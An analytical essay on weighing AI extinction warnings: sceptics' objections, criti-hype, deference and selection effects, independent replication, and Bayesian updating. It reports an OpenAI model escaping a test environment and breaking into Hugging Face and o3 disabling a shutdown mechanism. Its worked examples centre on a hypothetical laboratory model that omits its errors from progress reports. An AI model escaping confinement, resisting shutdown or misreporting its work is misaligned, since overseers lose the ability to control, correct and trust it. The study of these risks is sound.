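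In his posts, Coxon makes one claim about what people at the laboratories believe and another about the danger itself. He is a direct witness to the beliefs, and the replies from Hubinger and Amodei support his account. He also says that AI systems will soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power, but he does not explain why they would kill everyone. That argument comes from earlier works, such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

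Hubinger's estimate also added little to the case for extinction, because anyone who knew his earlier views could have predicted his reply. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, notes that Hubinger had posted similar warnings for years and had said in a 2022 talk that he expected a model to kill people if it thought it could.

The thread's reach was much harder to predict. Another safety researcher had resigned from Anthropic in February and drawn little attention. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, attributes the difference partly to the appeal of fear and partly to the press, since Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with *The Wall Street Journal* before posting. But Lambert also points to events earlier in the year, including AI's breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and an incident in which an OpenAI model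 escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. These events were new evidence about what AI can do, so whatever attention they explain was not amplification.

### Publicity and profit

Many sceptics responded by discussing who benefits from such warnings. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) did so in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, as did the science writer Ball (2026) in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. A month later, the communication professor Serazio (2026) made similar points in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, as did the freelance writer Jones (2026) in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*. Three of the four also gave reasons to doubt the claim itself.

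| Critic | About publicity and profit | About the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus | Talk of doom brings AI companies more investment | Nobody has shown how AI would kill every last human |
| Ball | Frightening claims get attention and distract from present harms | Hubinger's figure has no stated basis, and the Hugging Face incident showed poor security |
| Serazio | A technology that could end civilisation sounds worth buying | None; the risks can be real |
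| Jones | Companies criticise themselves to advertise their power | There is no evidence of self-improving AI, and past predictions failed |

Arguments about publicity and profit, like other arguments from motive, can at most undercut the warnings. Serazio respects this limit, writing that a warning can be "*both* alarmist and advertising".

The charge also fits Coxon poorly. He left the industry altogether, accused his former employers of recklessness and suggested that a ban might be necessary, which would be an unlikely way to promote their products. Ball and Lambert both think he was sincere. His warning might still help the companies, as Serazio argues, but an effect he did not intend is not evidence of why he believed it.

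Marcus writes that investors put in billions more every time someone says AI will kill everyone. He gives no data to separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of progress in AI, which would both attract investors and frighten people. Even if he is right, the harm done by repeating a claim is a reason to be careful about repeating it but doesn't show that it is false.

Several critics use the term "criti-hype", coined by Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) quotes his definition, "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Suppose a company advertises that its model will soon do every office job, and a critic warns that the model will soon put every office worker out of work. The critic sounds like an opponent of the company but has accepted its estimate of what the model can do. If the critic took that estimate from the advertisement,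 a reader who treats the warning as independent confirmation of the model's abilities is counting the same evidence twice.

A risk estimate can be criti-hype and still be correct, since the company may have tested its model thoroughly. The label fits less well when people ran their own tests, because they did not get their estimate from the company's advertising.

Jones changes the meaning of criti-hype by defining it as the use of "hyperbolic self-criticism" to promote a technology's power. Vinsel's definition describes where criticism gets its material and what it leads to, while Jones's adds a motive and a judgement that the criticism is exaggerated. Anyone who calls Coxon's warning criti-hype in Jones's sense must first show that he exaggerated, and cannot use the label as proof.

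### Objections to the claim itself

Marcus makes the most useful objection to the claim. He expects superintelligence eventually, but says he has never seen anyone explain carefully how a superintelligent machine with a motive to take over could kill every human. He finds the account in Yudkowsky and Soares's book unconvincing, and thinks people who predict extinction know little about how wars work.

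Defenders of the argument often reply that a novice can expect to lose to a chess grandmaster without knowing which moves the grandmaster will play. This is a fair reply to a demand for an exact plan, but it supports predicting that humans would be defeated, not that they would go extinct. Humans are spread across the planet, and an AI system that had taken control might not need to kill them all. Marcus's objection is therefore a good reason to think extinction less likely than some lesser catastrophe, but a weaker reason to dismiss the lesser catastrophe. Lambert, for example, considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing but still takes biological risks and attacks on critical infrastructure seriously.

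Marcus's title also denies a stronger claim than Coxon made. Coxon wrote that AI developers believe AI *could* kill everyone by the end of the decade, while the title denies that it is going to. Someone can agree with the title and still think a 5% chance of extinction would be an emergency. In another post, quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, Marcus says Coxon exaggerates what AI will do soon but gives a "disconcerting (and plausible)" account of thinking at the laboratories.

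When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, he cited the Hugging Face incident. Ball questions this evidence, citing the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Staff could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention. This weakens the incident as evidence that people can no longer control AI. It is still some evidence, because the model went beyond what its engineers had told it to do, and careless operators are among the concerns of people who worry about AI.

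Skeptics of AI self-improvement disagree about how much evidence there is for it. Jones says there is no evidence that AI can improve itself in the way Hubinger fears. Lambert says AI tools already help to develop better AI, but argues that human bottlenecks and the models' uneven abilities will keep the gains much smaller than many insiders expect. Lambert's argument is stronger because it accepts the observed speed-up and disputes only what will follow from it. If it is right, superintelligence will take longer to arrive and people will have more time to notice problems, though the eventual outcome could still be the same.

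Jacobin instead argues that a language model can't have dangerous goals because it has no more goals than a thermostat, and that the "goals" researchers attribute to it are only regularities in its output. This is a reasonable objection to anyone who infers a desire to survive from a model's behaviour. But a regularity can be dangerous even if the model wants nothing. OpenAI's o3 disabled Palisade's shutdown mechanism, whether or not it wanted to survive, and a more capable system with a similar tendency could do serious damage.

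The remaining objection is that people have predicted disaster before. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls alarm about AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, such as the predictions of worldwide famine in the 1960s. A list of past warnings is a biased sample if it leaves out the ones that came true. Nobody would be around to record a correct warning of extinction, so the record would contain only failures even if some of those warnings had described a serious risk.

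Jones cites failed forecasts by technology executives, including Bill Gates's prediction in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years. These failures are a good reason to distrust executives who promise great things from their products, but Coxon was not making that kind of promise. Lambert says that the researchers who bet early on AI have been right about its capabilities "again and again", but he does not think this guarantees that they are right about what comes next. The two track records cover different people and different kinds of prediction, so a critic who uses either one has to explain why it applies to Coxon.

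### Agreement among people who worry

Ball reports that Senator Bernie Sanders said you would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves are giving these warnings. The experts' agreement is stronger evidence if more of them formed their views independently.

Some people in AI safety have worried for years about counting the same evidence more than once. *Dangers of deference*, a 2022 essay, warns that this happens when many members of a group adopt one another's opinions. The problem gets worse when people defer to whoever already has the most followers. The essay also points out that people who defer learn a conclusion without the details behind it, so they cannot tell how new evidence should change it.

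Copying does not always make a group more alarmed. According to the essay, followers may adopt a view their leader only pretends to hold for public relations. If Coxon is right that senior researchers tone down their fears for the press, people who copy their public statements will be less worried than the researchers are.

One commenter on the essay defends deference, arguing that adopting mainstream thinkers' views saves a great deal of time and probably makes people more accurate. Another suggests deferring only about what is worth investigating, so that someone who hears that Hubinger is worried would read his reasons before adopting his estimate. This keeps most of the benefit of listening to experts without adding a copied opinion to the count.

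Agreement can mislead even when nobody defers to anyone else. The economist Philip Trammell has described how this happens when people hear an argument in stages. People who find the opening unconvincing leave, while the rest stay to hear replies to their objections. After several rounds, most of the people who know the argument well believe it, because nearly everyone else has left.

Suppose that 1,000 people start on an argument with five steps, and that each step convinces 80% of those who hear it:

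| Step | People who hear it | People it convinces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 800 |
| 2 | 800 | 640 |
| 3 | 640 | 512 |
| 4 | 512 | 410 |
| 5 | 410 | 328 |

Of the 410 people who reach the last step, 80% accept the conclusion, but those who accept it are only 33% of the people who started. Each sceptic rejected a step that most of the remaining listeners accepted, so each one looks unreasonable to the believers, even though two thirds of the original group rejected a step.

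These figures do not show that the argument is unsound. Selection makes agreement weaker evidence, but it does not change the strength of any step. Suppose each of the five steps would convince 90% of listeners if the argument were sound and 80% if it were unsound. Of the people who reached the last step, 90% would accept a sound argument and 80% an unsound one, so one such person's agreement would have a likelihood ratio of only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. If randomly chosen people instead heard all five steps, and accepted the conclusion only if every step convinced them, 59% would accept the sound argument and 33% the unsound one. One such person's agreement would have a ratio of about 1.8.

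Hiring can have a similar effect. Newton writes that Anthropic's sense of doom attracts talent to the company. If so, the number of worried employees there partly reflects who applies. Lambert writes that life at the leading laboratories distorts people's view of technical progress, which would give their estimates a shared error. Neither point shows that the employees are wrong about the risk.

Selection may also hide some arguments for worry. Someone who discovered an easy way to build a dangerous AI system would have a good reason not to publish it. The public case for worry may therefore not be the strongest one possible, though readers can hardly give much weight to arguments that nobody has stated.

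### Agreement among sceptics

The same problems affect people who reject the warnings. In the five weeks after Coxon's thread, Marcus, Ball, Jacobin, Jones and Serazio all argued that talk of extinction helps to sell AI. Hearing this argument five times gives a reader no more reason to accept it than hearing it once, even if all five writers thought of it separately. The repetition might still make the case against the warnings seem to be growing.

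Sceptics also defer to others. In Talking Points Memo, Josh Marshall agrees with Marcus that people who predict extinction know little about the fields in which they expect the disaster to begin. But Marshall says he lacks Marcus's particular knowledge, so his agreement adds little evidence for Marcus's claim. Marshall also noticed left-leaning critics reflexively dismissing the warnings as an attempt to scare people, and thought this response fitted their assumptions too easily.

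Trammell's point applies in reverse to people who leave an argument at the first step. They never hear the replies to their objection, and if they mostly talk to others who left at the same step, they may come to believe that no reply exists. People who have read only the headline of Marcus's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book would be a better example than Marcus himself, who reviewed the book at length. Careers can also sort people, because someone who thinks AI is overrated is unlikely to spend years at an AI laboratory and may be more likely to write about AI's failures.

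None of this makes the sceptics' arguments unsound. Marcus's objection about the missing route to extinction would be just as good even if every other sceptic had copied it from him.

### When the argument replaces the authority

In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky describes judging a claim by its arguments instead of by how many people endorse it. In his example, a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising statement about rocks. With nothing else to go on, a listener might give the geologist's statement a 90% chance of being true and the teenager's 10%. If both then present equally good technical cases, and the listener understands them and confirms their references, the geologist's statement is at most slightly more credible.

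The reason is that an expert's belief is evidence only because of how it came about. If a statement is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and those arguments tend to convince experts. Someone who hears only that an expert believes the statement has to infer that good arguments exist. Someone who has the arguments no longer needs that inference:

P(true | argument and expert's belief) = P(true | argument)

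Yudkowsky compares this with a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and usually makes the pavement slippery. If we know only that it is night, there is a 9% chance that the pavement is slippery. Once we know the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90%, and learning that it is night doesn't change it, because night makes the pavement slippery only through the sprinkler.

People can examine the premises of the extinction argument in this way. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* identifies three explicit premises in Yudkowsky and Soares's book: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect, and all existing plans to prevent this will fail. Lawfare judges the thesis unproven because it depends on open questions, including how hard alignment is and whether a misaligned AI would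 succeed in overthrowing humanity. These criticisms don't depend on how many people have read about Coxon.

Breaking up the argument also helps with Ball's complaint that nobody asked how Hubinger reached his figure. One can estimate the chance of extinction within a decade by multiplying the chance that someone builds a superintelligence in that time by the chance of each of the three premises, given the earlier steps. If all four chances were equal, each would have to be about 56% to give 10%. Someone who put each at 20% would get 0.16%. Hubinger may not have reasoned like this, but the calculation shows what he and a sceptic would have to disagree about, and that an estimate of 10% does not require near certainty about any step.

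Yudkowsky acknowledges limits to the rule. An expert is more likely to know of evidence against a claim, so it means more when an expert offers no counterargument. Some steps in an argument also rely on judgement that takes decades to acquire. Most importantly, the listener has to be able to follow the argument. Yudkowsky gives global warming as an example of where the advice fails, because there is so much evidence that most people would do worse by checking it themselves than by choosing whom to trust.

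One commenter on the essay says that the arguments people present are often only a small part of what convinced them. Another warns that popular cranks succeed with listeners who wrongly think they understand the technical details. A single flaw can ruin an argument, and someone who checks only part of it may miss the flaw.

A reader who cannot assess every premise must rely on testimony, but can ask different people about different premises. Researchers at AI laboratories are in a good position to say how fast models are improving and how well alignment methods work. Marcus rightly doubts that this makes them experts on whether a machine could kill everyone, and people who study pandemics or war might know more about that. Coxon's opinion on that question deserves much less weight than his account of what his colleagues told him. Critics' expertise is limited too. For example, a professor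 of communication can explain why frightening stories sell, but that expertise does not cover whether alignment will work.

### Two forecasts in November

Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive are a good test of these ideas because many readers cannot judge the evidence and instead look at whether forecasters agree. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of the update's authors now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. The same month, the news site Nextgov/FCW reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

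The authors of the AI Futures update do not count as separate signals. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. If that estimate is too high, all of their forecasts are likely to be too early. (The estimate is also evidence against Jones's claim that there is no sign of AI improving AI.)

Sentinel's new date adds almost nothing if Sentinel changed it because the AI Futures Project had changed its own, but adds a whole signal if Sentinel relied on separate evidence and methods. The most likely case is between these, because anyone forecasting AI in late 2026 was watching many of the same model releases, test results and company statements. If the correlation between the two groups' errors were 0.8, the formula for the effective number of sources would give 2/1.8, or about 1.1 independent forecasts. A correlation of 0.5 would give about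 1.3. The two announcements therefore probably amount to slightly more than one signal. The forecasts are also for slightly different milestones, since AI that can replace the best AI researchers might not be better than people at everything else.

Suppose a reader had given AI a 30% chance of replacing the best AI researchers by the end of 2027, and thinks the AI Futures update is twice as likely if this is true as if it is false. The update raises the reader's probability to 46%. Counting Sentinel's forecast as equally strong and fully independent would raise it to 63%, while using a likelihood ratio of 1.2 to allow for the overlap between the forecasts would raise it to 51%. A reader who had reached 63% and then learned of the overlap should go down to about 51%, or to 46% if Sentinel had merely followed AI Futures. Returning to 30% would ignore the estimate of faster research, which is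 evidence no matter how many forecasters rely on it.

Warnings like Hubinger's and forecasts like these both depend partly on how quickly AI is progressing inside a few companies. Someone who became more worried after Coxon's thread because insiders expected rapid progress, and more worried again in November because forecasters expected it too, may have counted some of that progress twice. The forecasts are evidence about when powerful AI will arrive, but they have little bearing on whether it would try to harm people or could kill everyone.

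## Tests that tell amplification from error

A test can separate true claims from false ones only if its result is more likely for one than for the other. At the end of 2027, people will be able to compare the AI Futures Project's forecast with what happened, and the result will hardly depend on how many readers repeated the forecast.

The invented laboratory reported that its model omitted its errors from 12 in 100 reports. The table gives the most likely result for each of six tests of that claim.

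| Test | True and amplified | Exaggerated and amplified | False and amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing to root evidence | The posts lead to one report | The posts lead to one report | The posts lead to one report |
| Counting independent roots | One | One | One |
| A fresh test | About 12 omissions in 100 new jobs | About 4 | None, or almost none |
| Replication by people with opposed interests | Critics also find about 12 | Critics find about 4 | Critics find none |
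| Changing one condition (new scorers, same logs) | The new scorers count 12 | They count 4 | They count none |
| A prediction recorded in advance ("at least 10 in the next 100") | It comes true | Some omissions occur, but fewer than 10 | No omissions occur |

The first two rows are the same in every column. A reader who traces the thousand posts to one report learns that the posts add no further evidence, but would learn the same thing even if the scorers had misread every log. Tracing and counting therefore measure amplification, while the other four tests bear on whether the claim is true and how large the effect is.

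Tracing a claim can still lead to evidence about whether it is true, since auditors sometimes find that a cited source contradicts the claim. In that case, the source's contents are the evidence against it. Similarly, a reader who finds three independent roots instead of one learns how much evidence there is, but two of the three could be failed replications.

A fresh test of a model's behaviour has to use the same version of the model that the laboratory used, a precaution that the new question sets for benchmarks did not need. A developer who sees a thousand posts about hidden errors may retrain the model to list its errors. The new version would then pass the test even if the original claim was true.

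Changing one condition is most useful for testing claims about causes. For example, clearer instructions stopped o3 from resisting shutdown. Suppose the laboratory had limited each progress report to 200 words, and the omissions fell from 12 to 1 when testers removed the limit. The original count would still be right, but it would no longer support a headline about an AI that lies to its makers.

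A recorded prediction is informative only if it could easily have failed. "The model will make a mistake next year" would come true whether or not the model leaves errors out of its reports. "The model will leave errors out of at least 5 of its next 100 reports" would come true more than 99% of the time if the true omission rate is 12%, and less than 1% of the time if it is 1%. Writing the number down first also stops people from deciding afterwards that they had meant 2 omissions.

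### Measuring the feedback itself

Tracing shows that the thousand posts come from one report, but not how many of them exist only because earlier posts made the report popular. To find out, someone would have to show the same reports to several separate groups of readers and compare what became popular in each.

In their music market, Salganik and colleagues offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 7,149 people in one experiment and 7,192 in a second. In each experiment, about 1,400 people chose songs without seeing other people's choices. The rest joined one of eight groups of about 700 and could see how often earlier members of their own group had downloaded each song. Every group started with the same songs and no downloads.

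Salganik and colleagues compared each song's share of downloads in every pair of the eight groups and averaged the 28 differences. If a song got 10% of downloads in four groups and 2% in the other four, 16 of the 28 pairs would differ by 8 points, and the average difference would be about 4.6 points. Some difference would arise by chance, so they also split the independent listeners into random halves 1,000 times and measured the difference between the halves. Songs' shares varied more between the eight groups than between these halves, and they varied most in the second experiment, which listed the most downloaded songs first.

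Quality, defined as popularity among the independent listeners, still mattered. The sociologist van de Rijt (2019) reanalysed the data in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, splitting each group's downloads into an earlier and a later half. The table shows how closely the songs' popularity matched their quality, where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relation. The group figures are averages across all eight groups.

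| Order of songs | Earlier half | Later half | Later half if nobody saw others' choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Most downloaded first | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The match improved in 15 of the 16 groups. In the remaining group, a song that was not particularly popular elsewhere beat the song that came first in every other group. Van de Rijt considers the correction almost complete by the end, a description that fits the first experiment better than the second.

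In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) tested whether false popularity could sustain itself by inverting the popularity ranking, so that the least downloaded song appeared to be the most downloaded. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the best song recovered from the bottom of the list. According to van de Rijt, it had 75 downloads to the worst song's 74 among later participants in one group, and 99 to 58 in another.

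Van de Rijt explains such recoveries with an example. Suppose only 15% of people would choose A over B if left alone, but 95% of the first people happen to choose A. If the next people give their own taste and the crowd equal weight, 55% of them choose A. Later people then see a smaller majority for A, and its lead keeps shrinking. The error can last only if each new person is at least as likely to choose A as the people before them. Carol and Dan meet this condition in the cascade model because they ignore their own trials. Real people usually give more weight to their own evidence. In a laboratory version of the cascade, when about 90% of the earlier guesses that participants saw were wrong, they made the same wrong guess only 77% of the time.

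Undeserved popularity may be harder to correct for claims about AI than for songs. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, found that popularity affected which songs people listened to, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. Opening the laboratory's logs would be the equivalent of listening, but most people who repeat its result never do so. The order in which a website lists items may also matter more than the counts it displays. In one experiment described in *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021), a story's position had twice the effect of social influence.

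AI agents seem to correct themselves less than people do. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the music experiment with 13 AI models, whose agents read song titles and lyrics and decided what to recommend. Seeing earlier recommendations in a randomly ordered list shifted the agents' choices, compared with those of agents acting alone, about nine times as much as it had shifted people's. When the list put the most recommended songs first, the agents' choices shifted about four times as much as people's had, and on average popularity moved no closer to quality between the first half and the second.

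The comparison with people is rough, because only the people heard real music. More capable models also herded less, so the newest ones might do better. But if AI agents write many of the posts about a claim, a reader has less reason to expect that its popularity will eventually match its quality.

Researchers could adapt the design by giving eight groups of readers the same 48 reports on AI safety. If the laboratory's report became popular in one group but not in the others, its prominence would be mostly luck. If it came first in all eight, readers would evidently have liked it anyway. Neither outcome would show whether the model leaves out its errors, since independent readers can all prefer a false report. But if tests had since shown which of the 48 reports were right, the researchers could estimate the amplification ratio by comparing how far the true and false ones spread.

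### Which kind of independence is worth having

Several of these tests need a second group of people, and it is not obvious how separate the two groups should be. Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that experts should be autonomous, meaning that one expert's verdict should not directly influence another's. They may still hear each other's evidence and arguments if they judge these for themselves. Dellsén compares this to a doctor giving a second opinion. She may privately put some weight on the first doctor's diagnosis, but the patient wants to know what she would conclude from the symptoms and test results alone. Likewise, a second laboratory should publish what its own jobs showed, even if its staff trust the first laboratory's result more than their own.

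Dellsén also offers a proof that agreement among more autonomous experts is more reliable. It compares two groups whose members are individually just as likely to accept a claim. The members of one group depend more on each other, so that group agrees more often. Dellsén then assumes that both groups are equally likely to agree on the claim if it is true. So the dependent group's extra agreement must all be on false claims, which makes its agreement less reliable.

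The philosopher Wright (2024) objects in *The Value of Independence between Experts* that the conclusion depends entirely on this last assumption. Suppose an autonomous group agrees on 50% of true claims and 10% of false ones, so its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 5. If a dependent group agrees on 50% of true claims and 20% of false ones, its ratio is only 2.5. But if the extra agreement is on true claims, the figures might be 60% and 10%, giving a ratio of 6. Probability theory alone does not determine which will happen.

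Dependence between experts can help when they know different things. One might know how the laboratory's logging software works, and another how its scorers counted errors. Alone, neither could rule out every innocent explanation for the 12 omissions, but after talking they might rule them all out and correctly agree.

Wright therefore defends independence on other grounds, with a mechanism called critical triangulation. A group that examines a claim from a wider range of relevant viewpoints is less likely to accept it in error, because someone is more likely to notice a flaw. Autonomy helps because an expert who defers to a colleague does not use her own knowledge, but it is not enough. Ten identical experts who decide separately are like one expert who checks the same evidence ten times. To judge a policy's effect on unemployment, Wright would prefer a macroeconomist, an experimental economist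 and a sociologist to three macroeconomists from the Federal Reserve.

Wright accepts that this claim about how groups reason may not hold in every case. The claim is also only that varied, autonomous groups agree on fewer false claims. They may agree on fewer true ones too, so their agreement is more reliable only if the extra viewpoints reduce false agreement by a larger proportion than they reduce true agreement. That seems likely if the experts are competent.

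For the laboratory's result, it therefore matters more that teams use different methods than that they work separately. Laboratories that never contact each other can still repeat the same mistakes if they use the same AI grader. It would be better for one team to write new jobs, another to read the logs by hand, and a third to check whether the supposed errors were really errors.

### How far a replication should move the reader

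The laboratory's report had put the reader at odds of 5:4, or 56%. Suppose that a second team now tests the same model on new jobs. If the claim is true, the team has a 30% chance of failing to reproduce the result. If it is false, the chance is 90%. The reader's odds become

after a failure: 5:4 × 0.3/0.9 = 5:12, or 29%

after a success: 5:4 × 0.7/0.1 = 35:4, or 90%

Even after the failure, the reader's probability stays above the initial 20%, because the failure's likelihood ratio of one third only partly offsets the report's ratio of 5.

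How strongly a failed test counts against a claim depends mainly on how often the test would miss a real effect. The next table varies only the chance that a true claim fails the test, and keeps the chance that a false claim fails at 90%.

| Chance that a true claim fails | Reader's probability after a failure | Reader's probability after a success |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 92% |
| 30% | 29% | 90% |
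| 60% | 45% | 83% |
| 85% | 54% | 65% |

In the last row, the failure lowers the reader's probability by only about 2 points. A critic could truthfully say that the result had "failed to replicate", but the test had little chance of finding an effect even if one existed. As the third row shows, a success in a weak test can still be strong evidence if the test seldom finds an effect that isn't there.

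Running too few jobs is a common reason for missing a real effect. If the model leaves out its errors in 12% of jobs, someone who tries five jobs has a 53% chance of seeing no omissions. With 20 jobs, the chance is 8%. Suppose a reader is 56% confident in the claim, and there would be no omissions if it were false. The reader's confidence should then fall to 40% after five jobs without an omission, or to 9% after 20. Easier jobs or different software could also hide the behaviour, and running more of the same jobs would not help.

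The replicators' interests matter as well. Suppose a company selling tools to detect hidden errors would report a success 80% of the time if the claim is true and 40% of the time if it is false. For a rival who has publicly called the claim hype, the figures are 50% and 5%. A reported success would raise the reader's confidence in the claim to 71% if it came from the company and 93% if it came from the rival. A reported failure would lower it to 29% if it came from the company but only to 40% if it came from the rival. Each replicator's report is more convincing when it goes against their interests. The two could make both outcomes more informative by agreeing on the jobs and the scoring before either sees any results.

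Calling every replication a success or a failure also hides exaggeration. Suppose the second team runs 400 jobs and finds 30 omissions, or 7.5%. The true rate is then probably between about 5% and 10%. Critics could call this a failure to reproduce the 12%, and supporters could call it confirmation of the behaviour. The better conclusion is that the model does leave out its errors, but less often than the laboratory reported.

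### When no test is available yet

Outsiders often cannot run any of these tests because the developer restricts access to the model. Until someone can, the reader should stay at the 56% they reached after reading the report and ask for evidence that is easier to share, such as the logs and scoring rules. If laboratories usually refuse such requests, a refusal is only weak evidence against the result. For example, if this laboratory would refuse 80% of the time with a true result and 90% of the time with a false one, a refusal would lower the reader from 56% to 53%. A refusal would be stronger evidence if the laboratory normally published its logs and made an exception for this result.

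The developer may also replace the model before anyone repeats the test. The reader can then keep the 56% for the old model but needs a separate estimate for the new one. Suppose the new model has a 60% chance of leaving out its errors if the old one did, and a 20% chance if the old one did not. The probability that the new model does so is

0.56 × 0.6 + 0.44 × 0.2 ≈ 0.42

If a thorough test then shows that the new model lists all its errors, the probability for the old model falls to 38% rather than zero, because the developer may have fixed the problem, perhaps in response to the publicity. The old dispute still matters to anyone judging whether the laboratory's reports are reliable, though users who have already moved to the new model can mostly ignore it.

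No present test can settle a claim about the distant future, such as that people will lose control of AI by 2040. A reader can still ask what the claim implies about the next year or two and record a prediction. Suppose they give the claim a 10% chance, and think models are 80% likely to pass some milestone in evading human monitors by the end of next year if the claim is true, but 50% likely if it is false. Passing the milestone would raise the 10% to 15%, and missing it would lower it to 4%. Several such milestones could change the estimate further, but one breakthrough might cause models to pass many at once, and these would not count as separate confirmations. Until the results are in, the reader has to base the estimate on the arguments.

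Some decisions have to come before the test. Suppose a company must decide this week whether to pay $2,000 for a person to check the model's work. If the claim is true, unchecked errors will cost the company $20,000. The check is worth buying if

probability that the claim is true > 2,000 / 20,000 = 10%

At a probability of 56%, the expected loss without the check is about $11,000. Even if a replication failed and the probability fell to 29%, the expected loss would be nearly $6,000, so the company has no reason to wait for the replication. But a manager who discovers that the thousand posts share one source, and overcorrects by lowering the probability to 5%, would expect to lose only $1,000 and would cancel the check.

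Waiting makes more sense when a test could change the decision. Suppose checking is impossible and the only safeguard is to replace the model for $15,000, which is worthwhile only if the claim is more than 75% likely to be true. At 56%, the company should keep the model for now, but a successful replication would raise the probability to 90% and justify replacing it. If the replication would take a week and most of the possible losses would come after that, the company should wait for the result.
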